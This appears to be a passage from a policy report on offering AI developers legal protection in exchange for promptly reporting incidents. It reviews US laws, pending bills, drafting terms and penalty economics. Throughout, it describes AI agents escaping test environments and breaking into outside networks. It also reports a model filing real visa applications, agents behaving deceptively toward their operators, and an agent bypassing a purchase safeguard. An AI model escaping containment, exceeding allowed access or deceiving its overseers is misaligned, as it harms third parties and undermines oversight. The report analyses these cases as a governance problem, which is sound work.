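The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is a closer model for an AI bargain because it covers accounts of incidents rather than technical clues. It requires companies in sectors such as energy and banking to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties begin only when the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency missed an October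 2025 deadline for the rule and postponed it to 2026.

Congress gave the companies two main protections in return. No federal, state or local authority may use information obtained solely through the report to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it, unless that authority has expressly agreed to accept the report in place of one it requires itself. Unlike the 2015 Act, the 2022 law does not limit this restriction to the company's lawful activities, so a company whose security was poor can rely on it much more safely.

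The other protection is a rule of evidence that bars both sides in a lawsuit from using the report in court or demanding it before trial. The rule also covers drafts and notes that the developer made solely to prepare the report, but not the developer's ordinary records. In the payroll example, the payroll company's lawyers could not obtain the report, but they could obtain the server logs and staff messages the developer used to write it. An agency cannot create such a rule by signing an agreement, because the agreement would not bind the courts or the private plaintiff.

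A company that does not report can lose the protection against enforcement. The agency can ask it for information and, if it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, issue a subpoena. If the answers suggest grounds for a penalty or a prosecution, the agency may pass them to regulators or the Justice Department, which may use them. A regulator could therefore use facts against the company that it could not have used if the company had reported them on time.

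Even when a company reports promptly, the law lets prosecutors use the report to pursue a crime arising from the incident. As with the 2015 Act, this does not harm a company that was the victim, but it puts a developer at risk of prosecution if its agent was the intruder.

The reporting duty also fits that developer badly, because it covers incidents that a company itself experiences. OpenAI might have to describe the damage to its own research systems but not what its agents did at Hugging Face. The law also allows voluntary reports of other cyber incidents and extends its protections to them. A developer might be able to report its agents' actions that way, though Congress did not write the provision with escaped agents in mind.

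### Laws that limit damages and leave regulators alone

Congress has also protected risky industries by limiting what injured people can recover. It passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when makers of security equipment feared that one failure could bankrupt them. Under the Act, the Department of Homeland Security reviews a product and tells the seller how much insurance to carry. If the product fails in a terrorist attack, victims must sue in federal court and cannot get punitive damages, and the seller's liability is capped at the required insurance. If the product has passed a stricter review, the seller also gains a defence that can defeat most claims, unless the seller deceived the department.

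An AI company could seek approval for a model that detects attacks. The law would almost certainly not cover the escape of a test agent, because it applies only to acts of terrorism, which involve weapons or methods designed or intended to cause mass harm.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for nuclear accidents. The operator of a large reactor carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large US reactors pay into a shared pool, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Beyond that the operator owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide more. In return, the operators give up most of their legal defences after a sufficiently serious accident, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

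None of this stops the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from fining an operator or closing a reactor. In 1988 Congress went further with contractors at the government's own nuclear sites. The same law that kept the government's promise to pay their accident claims also let the Department of Energy penalise them for breaking safety rules. Because the government was covering the cost of their accidents, it needed another way to make them careful.

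That combination is the reverse of an enforcement shield, because it caps private claims but leaves regulators with all their powers. It would be hard to copy for AI. The operators of the country's more than 90 large reactors share the cost of one accident, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and insurers have little experience of what an AI accident costs.

### What the AI bills would protect

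The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from claims over errors that their AI makes when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use it in their work. In exchange, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the developer must publish and maintain documentation of the product's training data, limits, known failures and design choices. The professional is then responsible for the error, but the developer loses the protection if it acts recklessly or fraudulently. The bill gives developers 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure.

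This bargain gives developers relief from private damages claims in exchange for disclosure, so a federal agency could not offer it alone. The bargain would not have covered the July break-in, because no licensed professional was using the model. Lummis is leaving the Senate in January 2027, so the bill would need a new sponsor.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, from September 2025, would restrain regulators instead. A company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal rule that hinders an AI product. The company would have to explain the product's benefits and risks and how it would control those risks. The agency responsible for the rule would review the request, but the White House office could overturn a refusal. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten. If the product harmed consumers, the company would have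 to report the harm within 72 hours.

The bill comes close to the bargain the White House has in mind, but its waivers apply only to agency rules. The main federal claims against a developer whose agent escapes come from statutes, such as section 5 of the FTC Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waiving a rule does not change a statute. The bill would be more useful to a company whose product is subject to detailed federal rules, such as an AI medical device.

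Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, drafted in June 2026, deals only with competition law. If three developers agreed to postpone a model because it was too good at designing biological weapons, they could break antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from agreeing to withhold a product even when their motives are sound. The amendment would exempt such agreements, along with exchanges of information about serious AI risks. These risks include weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over a model, and theft by certain foreign governments.

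The companies would have to tell the attorney general and the FTC in advance what the risk is and what they plan to limit. The government would have to keep that notice confidential and could use it only to seek an injunction, a court order stopping the agreement. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety reasons. The draft rules out price-fixing and market division when companies exchange information, but it does not repeat those limits for agreements to delay a model, perhaps because any such agreement restricts supply.

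The exemption is weaker than a true immunity, because it does not apply if the attorney general or the FTC determines that the companies are not acting in good faith or are behaving in an unreasonably anticompetitive way. An enforcer that changes its mind could therefore put the protection in doubt. A developer would be relying on the judgement of future FTC commissioners, much as it would with a policy statement. Critics of antitrust waivers mainly object that companies can use them to keep out rivals.

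A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would limit the government's power to block a model rather than its power to punish a company. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the version Politico published on 16 October 2026, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This test would protect developers from arbitrary bans. But officials would have to prove their case before the harm occurred, when the developer would hold most of the evidence, so the test would work much better if developers had to report warning signs promptly. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

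| Law or bill | Whose claims or powers it limits | What the company does in return | Would it shield a developer whose agent breaks into a stranger's network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 information-sharing law | People suing over the sharing; regulators using the data | Shares technical details through the right channel | No, and prosecutors could use the details |
| 2022 reporting law | Regulators and plaintiffs using the report | Reports within 72 hours | Partly: it protects the report but not the conduct |
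| SAFETY Act | People suing after a terrorist attack | Gets approval and carries insurance | Almost certainly not |
| Price-Anderson Act | People suing after a nuclear accident | Carries insurance, pays into a pool and gives up defences | No |
| RISE Act (proposed) | People harmed when a professional relies on AI | Publishes and updates documentation | No |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Agencies enforcing a waived rule | Controls risks and reports harm | Only against a penalty under the waived rule |
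| Latta amendment (proposed) | Antitrust enforcers and plaintiffs | Acts in good faith and gives notice of joint limits | No |

Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again.

### The case for and against trading immunity for openness

Haykel examines deals that give developers immunity from private lawsuits if they accept audits or publish information. His main argument for these deals is that a developer with less to fear from disclosure has more reason to open its records, and outsiders may then find a dangerous flaw before it hurts anyone. Lawsuits usually begin after the injury. They are also hard to win when several companies built and deployed the system and no accepted standard defines reasonable care.

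He notes that participation is voluntary, so developers that are reckless or short of money can stay out. He adds that ordinary lawsuits may not deter them either, because such suits are hard to win. Voluntary participation is a serious problem for any shield, since the government would learn most about the companies that already behave well.

His other objections are mainly about audits. His example is a California bill, SB 813. Under the bill, private organisations would certify developers, and certified developers would gain a defence in injury lawsuits. The certifiers would need paying clients, so they might compete by being lenient. New AI abilities could make an audit obsolete within weeks or months. The state attorney general could close down a bad certifier but might lack the technical knowledge to recognise one.

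The immaturity of the science underlies all of this. Haykel's example is Operator, an early OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs despite a built-in safeguard against unapproved purchases. If a leading developer could not make a simple safeguard work, he doubts that a certificate should excuse it from paying for the damage. The July 2026 break-ins are an example of the same problem with much higher stakes.

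These objections are weaker if developers can earn protection only by reporting incidents. An audit is partly a prediction that a system will behave safely, and that prediction can be wrong a month later. Officials do not need a mature science of AI safety to learn from a report that an agent entered a payroll company's server, because the report describes something that has already happened. Companies could still decline to participate, but Congress could address that as it did in 2022, by requiring reports and withholding protection from companies that fail to file them.

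Haykel also suggests narrower shields. Congress could limit immunity to one setting, as the RISE Act does, or cap damages. It could also bar claims only from customers who had agreed to use the product, so that bystanders such as the payroll company could still sue. He raises the possibility of making immunity conditional on both an outside audit and membership of a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault. These proposals limit only private liability, so a developer that wanted protection from federal penalties would need separate terms.

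Legislation is most valuable for protecting the report. Congress could extend the 2022 law's treatment of reports to cover AI incidents, including those in which the developer's own model was the intruder, and decide expressly whether prosecutors may use the reports. That would bind every agency, keep the report out of private lawsuits and leave victims free to sue on other evidence. It would take away far less from injured people than the RISE Act or the White House's March framework, so it might attract less opposition. But broad support may not be enough. Since September 2025, Congress has not managed to renew the 2015 Act for even a full year at a time, although both parties, major business groups and the administration support it.

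## Writing the terms of the exchange

The drafter has to settle ten points, whether the agency is publishing a reporting policy or signing an agreement after a particular incident. The terms below suit an agency that wants early reports of escaped AI agents and will give up some enforcement cases to get them.

| Item | Suggested term |
|---|---|
| Who gets protection | The company that built the model, any company running it, and staff who cooperate |
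| What counts as an incident | An AI agent uses a computer without the owner's permission, or gets out of the environment meant to contain it, even if it does no harm |
| Who receives the report | One office, on behalf of every agency that signs |
| Deadline | A short notice within 72 hours of discovery and a full account within 30 days |
| Legally required reports | They qualify, unless the agency offering protection already required them |
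| Immunity or use restriction | The agencies bring no civil case over the incident, and neither they nor prosecutors use the report, or leads from it, against the company |
| Exclusions | Deliberate crime, knowingly letting an intrusion continue, disabling alarms, ignoring a written warning, hiding evidence, or a repeat after a missed repair |
| Duty to repair | Stop the intrusion, tell the victim and fix the cause by an agreed date |
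| Confidentiality | Other developers get the technical details; the account of who knew what stays with the agencies |
| Duration | Protection for a reported incident is permanent, even if the policy ends |

### Who gets protection, and for which incidents

An agency's offer should cover those who operate AI agents as well as those who develop the models. Limiting it to the few developers of the most capable models would keep the number of reports manageable, but many agents run on models that anyone can download. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next, and that the worm adapted its strategy as it spread. The maker of a downloadable model may never learn of such an incident, because the logs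 belong to whoever runs the agent. The offer should also cover employees who cooperate, since otherwise an engineer may have reason to go to prosecutors before the company does.

Defining an incident is harder. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide for themselves what to report after an AI breakout. In October, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. According to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found and used the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. The episode did little harm, but any developer that tests agents on imitation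 websites would want to know about it.

A definition based on harm would miss this incident and some much more serious ones. California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research group GovAI. GovAI wants reporting rules to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

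The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would count near misses as safety incidents. It defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment. The weakness of this definition is that a developer's lawyers could debate the word "materially" for weeks. It is quicker to ask whether an agent used a computer without permission or got out of its test environment, because the developer can usually answer from its logs.

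Only successful escapes should count as reportable incidents. A developer may run thousands of hacking tests, and reports on every failed attempt would make the serious ones hard to find. This definition misses an agent that deceives its operators without leaving the test environment, so the agency may want to add serious deception once it has some experience reading reports.

### Where the report goes and how fast

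A developer should have to report to only one office, so that it cannot lose lenient treatment from the Justice Department by warning the wrong one. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a coordinator that would collect reports of dangerous AI capabilities, sort them and direct them to companies and agencies that can act. An agreement could use a similar coordinator and state that a report to it counts as a report made to every signing agency that day.

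The coordinator would also have to match reports. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital and the developer may each report it without knowing about the other. Warner's bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) link all reports of the same incident to a single identifier. Agencies could then see who reported first, which matters if they protect only companies that come forward before the government finds out.

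In October the White House said developers must disclose incidents "immediately", which leaves it unclear whether a company that reported on the third day complied. A 72-hour deadline is clearer and matches the 2022 law on cyber incidents. Staff will know little by then, so the notice should require only the basics, such as which system the agent entered and whether it is still running. A company that makes an honest mistake in the notice should keep its protection if it corrects the record promptly.

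The agreement must also define discovery, which Stolt-Nielsen and the Antitrust Division disputed. If the deadline runs from when a responsible employee learns of the incident, a company can delay it by not reading its alerts. But if it runs from when the company should have known, the government could cite any old log file as a reason to refuse protection. The suggested deadline runs from actual knowledge, because a developer can tell whether it has met that test before it decides to report.

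Governments often deny protection for reports that the law already requires, since they are entitled to that information anyway. But state reporting laws apply to the most dangerous AI incidents, so a blanket exclusion would give a developer federal protection for a minor escape but not for a catastrophe that it had to report to California. It makes more sense to exclude only reports that the federal agency offering protection already requires.

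The boundary between voluntary and compulsory reports may also move. In September, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reported that officials were expected to advance the rule under the 2022 law soon but that key details remained uncertain. Once the rule takes effect, some reports that infrastructure companies now volunteer will become compulsory. Those companies would gain the 2022 law's protections, but they could lose an agency's protection if that protection covered only voluntary reports.

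### What the government gives up

An agency cannot grant true immunity by itself. It can promise not to bring a case, or promise to restrict how officials use the report. The value of either promise depends on what other evidence exists.

A use restriction would do little to protect a developer whose victim has complete logs of the break-in. If the victim noticed nothing, the report may be investigators' only way to find the evidence, and a use restriction that also covers leads may protect the developer almost as well as a promise not to sue. If the restriction doesn't cover leads, an investigator could read the report, request the server logs it mentions and build the same case without quoting the report.

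If the agreement protects leads, prosecutors who later find other evidence must show that they did not get it through the report, which was the problem in Oliver North's case. They can make this easier by dating and sealing the evidence they already hold before anyone on the case opens the report. The FTC would need to do this with the documents it demanded from OpenAI and Anthropic, or a new report from either company could disrupt its investigation.

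Few people would object to excluding deliberate crime from protection, as US aviation's reporting programme does. Excluding recklessness is more difficult. After the July break-ins, a prosecutor could call almost any developer reckless if its hacking agent reached the internet, and a developer that expected this would not report. The agreement should instead list the conduct that forfeits protection, such as knowingly leaving an agent inside a stranger's system, switching off alarms, or ignoring a written warning about the same flaw.

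The agency could also specify that following certain guidance counts as reasonable care. Hoefer reports that NIST and two federal security agencies issued optional guidance in October on how developers can prepare for and respond to incidents during training. If the agency named this guidance, a developer that followed it could be confident that no one would treat an accidental escape as reckless.

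If an agreement excludes incidents involving concealment from protection, it should count only concealment by people. Otherwise, a developer could lose protection because its model had behaved deceptively, as OpenAI's agents did, and officials would be less likely to hear about one of the most worrying kinds of incident.

Repeat violations raise a similar problem, because a developer with good monitoring will find more escapes than one that rarely looks. Three reports in a year may reflect carelessness or unusually good detection. It is fairer to withdraw protection when the same flaw causes another incident after the developer's promised deadline for fixing it.

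### Repairs, secrecy and time limits

Unlike many conventional software flaws, a model's tendency to look for a way out of its test environment may not have a patch, so the agreement should say what counts as a repair. The developer might have to stop the test, close the route the agent used and let an outside expert try to break the new controls before testing resumes. GovAI recommends that regulators require plans to fix failures and then check that developers carry them out.

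The developer should also have to tell the victim about the intrusion, because a victim that does not know cannot change stolen passwords or warn its customers. A federal agency would also be in an uncomfortable position if it knew about the theft and kept quiet. Some companies will resist this requirement because it makes a lawsuit more likely.

Confidentiality works best if the developer separates the technical part of its report from the rest. Other developers need to learn quickly what technique the agent used, but they do not need the names of the engineers or the messages in which managers discussed what to do. The agencies can share the technical part and keep the rest confidential.

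An agency can promise only limited secrecy. The Freedom of Information Act lets it withhold confidential business information, and in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) the Supreme Court held that this includes information a company normally keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy, so a written assurance in the agreement would help. However, the Act gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, and House Democrats have signalled plans to investigate AI companies over autonomous hacks, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

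The agreement also needs separate dates for the reporting policy, the developer's duties and the protection. The agency might review its policy after a year and require the developer to preserve evidence for five years. Protection for an incident already reported should never expire, because the developer cannot withdraw its report when the policy ends.

### The White House memo of 7 December

The exact wording of the White House's safe-harbour memo matters a great deal here, but it remains unclear because reporters have paraphrased it. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24 based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes its terms most usefully. Agencies must review existing policies so they can limit liability for people and companies that find a vulnerability or incident and voluntarily report it to the government to repair damage and prevent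 more. The agencies have 12 months to prepare measures.

Stan writes that companies that report vulnerabilities remain responsible for fixing them and for strengthening their own defences. That duty makes more sense for a bank that has been attacked than for an AI developer, because stronger defences at the developer would not repair the damage at another company.

The published accounts therefore settle a few of the ten points, at least in outline. Voluntary reports qualify, including those about incidents that companies have no duty to disclose, and companies still have a duty to repair. The accounts do not set a deadline for companies, list exclusions or specify whether the protection is a use restriction or a promise not to bring a case. Agencies appear to have wide discretion over all these terms and could set them differently. The same report might then protect a developer from the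 FTC but give the SEC evidence against it.

The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) describes the memo as a temporary fix in case Congress does not renew the 2015 information-sharing law. The memo would be a poor substitute, because a president cannot bar lawsuits or grant antitrust exemptions by memo. A comment on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, similarly said of an earlier president's cybersecurity order that the executive branch cannot on its own indemnify companies or exempt what they share from public-records requests.

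More importantly, the White House's December memo tells agencies to propose protection but does not put any in force. A company that reported an incident on 8 December had the same legal rights as on 6 December. It probably could not sue an agency for ignoring the memo either. Presidents usually add a clause to prevent such suits, as Obama did in his *Memorandum on Establishment of the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center*, which created no right enforceable against the United States. Even if the December memo lacks such a clause, an instruction to make proposals gives a company little to enforce.

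The 12-month period may even delay some reports. A company that finds an incident in January 2027 might wait to see what protection its regulator offers in the autumn. Agencies could remove most of the incentive to wait by announcing now that any report made since 7 December 2026 will receive whatever protection they eventually adopt.

It is unclear whether a developer can qualify when its own model caused the incident. In the Korean account, the offer extends to companies that discover an incident, which a developer can do by reading old logs. Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force, also addressed the memo broadly, to "owners and operators of our nation's critical infrastructure and other sectors". LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), an article on a French technology site, went further in its summary of the November recommendation,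 saying that the task force wanted regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

The Express Tribune and Newsroom America, however, described legal relief in November for infrastructure providers and companies affected by attacks. Stan's account of the memo also concerns threats that companies face. These accounts are more detailed than LeMagIT's summary line, so the narrower reading seems more likely. A developer has an arguable claim to relief but should not count on it when deciding whether to report. An agency could settle the question with one sentence: "A company may qualify even if its own AI system caused the incident."

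### Agreements made before a test

Utah and the European Union have schemes written specifically for AI. In both, the company approaches the government before anything goes wrong.

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies. An agreement can give a company time to correct a violation before the state penalises it, reduce its fines, and specify when it must compensate users. The company has to show that it has the skills and money to test its AI technology, and a plan to control the risks. Under the 2024 law, an agreement initially lasted 12 months and could be extended once for another 12.

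In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The agreement covers about 190 common medicines and excludes riskier categories such as controlled painkillers. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI could renew prescriptions in that class on its own. Doctronic also obtained malpractice insurance for the system.

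An outside official can check these terms by counting 250 reviews, but couldn't check a promise as vague as "appropriate oversight." A federal agency could impose similar stages on hacking tests. For example, it could require a person to watch the first 50 runs of a new model before the developer relies on automated monitoring.

But Utah can relax only its own rules. Doctronic must still comply with federal drug law, and an injured patient can still sue. The state's treatment of incidents is also a poor model for exchanging protection for reports. Under the 2024 law, a participant must immediately report consumer harm, privacy breaches and unauthorised use of data, and the office may remove it from the programme as a result. Utah has good reason to stop a dangerous trial, but a company that expects to lose its protection if it reports an incident has a reason not to report it.

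Article 57 of the EU AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under a national authority's supervision for a limited time. If a company keeps to the plan it agreed with the authority and the plan's conditions, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities may not fine it for breaking the AI Act. The protection extends to other laws if the officials responsible for them actively supervised the project and gave guidance on compliance. The company remains liable for damage to other people, and the authority can suspend the test if a significant risk cannot be adequately controlled.

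The AI Act's protection from fines is firmer than an American policy statement because it is in legislation, and an official cannot withdraw it after the company has followed the plan. It is also fairly narrow. Suppose a developer agrees to test an agent on an isolated network and builds exactly what the plan describes, but the agent escapes. The developer would avoid a fine under the Act, but anyone the agent harmed could still sue, and prosecutors could still bring criminal charges. If an engineer had connected the network to the internet to save time, the developer could be fined too.

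A federal agency could borrow the European idea without running a full sandbox. It could invite developers to file test plans in advance. In return, it could promise not to treat an escape as reckless if the developer had followed its plan. The agency would have to read the plans, or a developer could gain protection by filing a bad one.

### A break-in that comes to light after three months

Suppose the FTC and the Justice Department have adopted the ten suggested terms. On day −90, a developer's agent escapes from a test, enters a dental supplier's server, and copies its customer records. On day −88, an automatic alert goes to a mailbox that nobody reads. On day 0, an engineer checking old logs finds the break-in. The developer notifies the coordinator and the supplier on day 2, submits its full account on day 28, and completes the repairs on time.

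The report meets the deadline because no responsible employee knew about the break-in before day 0. None of the exclusions applies, so officials sign an agreement covering the incident. If the drafter had instead started the 72-hour clock when the company "knew or should have known" of the break-in, an agency could argue that the clock started with the alert on day −88 and ran out on day −85, which would make the developer's notice 87 days late.

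| Exposure | Clock starts with actual knowledge | Clock starts when the company should have known |
|---|---|---|
| FTC case over the break-in | The FTC has given it up | The FTC can bring it |
| Criminal case | Prosecutors cannot use the report or its leads | Prosecutors can use both, though they would still struggle to prove intent |
| FTC case over a website claim that tests are isolated | The FTC can bring it, but only with independent evidence | The FTC can bring it and use the report |
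| Investor claims by the SEC, which did not sign | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| State enforcement | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| Lawsuit by the supplier | Unprotected | Unprotected |

The website claim has its own row because the FTC gave up its case over the break-in, but not over what the developer told customers about its tests. A developer that also wants protection for those statements must ask for it. The FTC might reasonably refuse to cover them, since the escape being accidental does not excuse misleading customers.

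The difference in wording would matter most on day 0. With a "should have known" clause, the developer's lawyer would see the unread alert and conclude that a report would give the FTC its evidence and might bring no protection. Because the supplier has noticed nothing for three months, the lawyer may well advise silence. The clause, which the drafter intended to punish poor monitoring, would discourage reports of old incidents, which are common.

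The developer should still face a consequence for leaving the alert unread. The agreement could require it to pay for an outside review of its alert system while still protecting it from enforcement over the break-in. The developer would know that cost before reporting, and most companies would accept it much more readily than losing all protection.

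## Setting the penalty for a company that reports

Under the suggested terms, the agencies give up their whole civil case over an incident that a developer reports. That may be more than they need to concede. It may also be too little to persuade developers to report, because much of the harm they risk by reporting can come from people other than federal enforcers.

### How large a discount the government must offer

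*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the basic rule. Suppose the government discovers an unreported violation with probability p and then imposes a fine of s. A violator that stays silent pays p × s on average, so it will report if the penalty for reporting is no more than p × s.

The dollar figures in the examples below are invented. If a developer has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and fined $50 million, staying silent costs it $10 million on average, so it would rather report if the fine for doing so were $9.9 million. A 75 per cent discount would not be enough, because the developer would still pay $12.5 million.

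A penalty just under p × s leaves deterrence almost unchanged, because a developer deciding how much to spend on containing its agents still expects an escape to cost about $10 million, whether it reports or not. The government no longer has to examine companies that have come forward, and a company that dislikes risk gets a fixed penalty instead of the chance of a larger one.

Self-reporting does not always save money overall. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) describes a 1993 model by Arun Malik in which regulators audit firms less often under self-reporting but punish them more often. Whether society gains therefore depends partly on how the cost of punishment compares with the cost of audits. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so collecting a few more penalties would probably cost little compared with searching for hidden incidents.

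Reporting also leads to earlier repair. In the model in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999), companies that report always clean up when the benefit justifies the cost, while silent companies clean up only if the authorities catch them. This may be the best argument for encouraging reports of AI break-ins, which can keep doing damage until someone acts.

The discount should shrink as the government's evidence grows. At a 20 per cent chance of discovery, the developer needs at least $40 million off its $50 million fine to make reporting worthwhile. If investigators already have most of the evidence and the chance is 90 per cent, $5 million off is enough. By this logic, the FTC should offer OpenAI and Anthropic very little for facts it has already demanded from them.

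In their basic model, Kaplow and Shavell assume that the violator knows what it did, knows p and s, and cares only about average cost. They also assume that an examination always reveals the truth, that no fine exceeds the violator's wealth, and that a report has no consequence except the penalty.

Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If investigators who examined the developer would still miss the break-in a quarter of the time, the highest workable penalty for reporting falls from $10 million to $7.5 million. If companies that cooperate only after investigators catch them pay half the $50 million fine, the highest workable penalty instead falls to $5 million. The assumption that a report has no other consequences is much harder to defend, because a report can lead to private lawsuits.

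### Adding private lawsuits

Suppose the developer would also owe $40 million in private damages if anyone discovered the incident. Staying silent now costs it 0.2 × $90 million, or $18 million, on average. If reporting makes it 80 per cent likely that the developer will pay those damages, reporting costs $32 million on average even with full federal immunity, so the developer stays silent.

If confidentiality cuts that likelihood to 30 per cent, reporting costs the company $12 million in expected damages. The government can then keep a penalty of up to $6 million and still get the report. In general, if D is the private damages and q is the chance of paying them after a report, the highest federal penalty at which the company would still report is p × (s + D) − q × D.

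| Situation | Average cost of silence | Average private damages after a report | Highest workable federal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private damages | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Reporting makes damages 80% likely | $18 million | $32 million | None: full immunity falls $14 million short |
| Confidentiality cuts that to 30% | $18 million | $12 million | $6 million |
| As above, but only a 5% chance of discovery | $4.5 million | $12 million | None: $7.5 million short |
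| 30% likely, 20% chance of discovery, no federal fine | $8 million | $12 million | None: $4 million short |

The last row resembles the position of a developer that faces only the FTC and has never broken an FTC order, since the agency usually cannot fine it. With no fine to waive, a federal promise can persuade the developer to report only if reporting makes private damages no more likely than staying silent does, which few reporting systems could guarantee.

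Fear of lawsuits already seems to discourage companies from keeping records. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, says this fear makes companies reluctant to share incidents with projects like the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms that he founded. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes the same problem in cyber insurance, where companies suppress investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

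Private lawsuits can also upset a regulator's bargain. Heyes discusses models in which a regulator tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere or later. If private groups sue over the tolerated violations, companies have less reason to keep their side of the deal, and overall compliance can fall.

Whether confidentiality leaves victims worse off depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If victims have a 30 per cent chance of recovering $40 million after a confidential report, they can expect $12 million on average. That is $20 million less than if the developer reported openly, but $4 million more than if it stayed silent. An agency that knows the developer would otherwise stay silent can therefore defend some secrecy as being in the victims' interest.

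The suggested duty to warn the victim complicates this, because a warned victim may sue without seeing the report. If the warning raises the chance of damages back to 80 per cent, full federal immunity is again not enough, so an agency that keeps the duty cannot rely on confidentiality alone.

### Why full immunity can weaken care

Immunity for reported incidents makes future incidents cheaper for the company. Suppose the developer could spend $6 million a year on better isolation and cut its annual chance of an escape from 50 to 10 per cent. If each escape costs it $18 million on average, the spending saves $7.2 million a year, more than it costs. With full federal immunity and a 30 per cent chance of private damages, the average cost of an escape falls to $12 million. The same spending then saves $4.8 million a year, so a developer that looked only at its own costs would not pay for the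 isolation.

If the government had kept the $6 million penalty, a reported escape would still have cost $18 million, and the isolation would have paid for itself. Full immunity makes the company less careful here and doesn't lead to any reports that a partial discount wouldn't also have produced.

Environmental groups objected to state laws that protected polluters who reported themselves. According to *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, a working paper, they argued that many of the protections gave polluters a "free pass" and removed their reason to avoid violations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly warns against blanket immunity for AI companies that obtain a safety certificate.

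The objection is weaker where the government was unlikely to impose a penalty anyway, because promising not to bring a criminal case that prosecutors could not win removes very little deterrence. A duty to make repairs also replaces some of the lost penalty. If the repairs cost the developer $4 million that it would not otherwise have spent, an escape is still expensive. But the government must count that cost when it sets the penalty, or the two together may again make reporting more expensive than staying silent.

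An agency will not know p or q precisely. If it sets the penalty too high, the company won't report, and if it sets the penalty too low, it gets the report but loses some deterrence. I expect losing the report to be worse when other developers are exposed to the same flaw, and losing deterrence to be worse when the developer could easily have prevented the incident.

### Making silence more expensive

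When a developer is unlikely to be found out, any offer gives it little reason to report. At a 5 per cent chance of discovery, even full immunity combined with confidentiality leaves the developer better off saying nothing (see table). Developers also differ in how likely they are to be found out, so a penalty low enough to persuade one whose victims keep poor logs would be lower than necessary for one whose victims are likely to notice.

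Instead of offering a larger reward, the government can increase the penalty for not reporting. When reporting makes damages 80 per cent likely, full immunity works only if the fine for an unreported incident rises from $50 million to $120 million, or if the chance of discovery rises from 20 to about 36 per cent. Innes points out that a higher penalty for failing to report costs the government nothing when companies report, because none of them has to pay it. But a federal agency cannot exceed the maximum fine set by statute, so Congress would often have to raise the maximum.

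Whistleblowers could raise the chance of discovery. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They recommend paying whistleblowers, protecting them, and letting them report anonymously. Because all their cases involve people who came forward, an agency cannot use the study to estimate how many others kept quiet or how far rewards would raise p.

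Tougher enforcement can also lead companies to hide more. In an earlier model that Heyes summarises, firms facing more frequent inspections or heavier penalties make their operations harder to inspect, and their environmental performance may worsen. He recommends fewer but more thorough inspections. An AI developer could respond to a heavier fine by deleting its agents' logs after a week, so an agency that raises the fine should also require developers to keep those logs.

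### Incidents the company has not found

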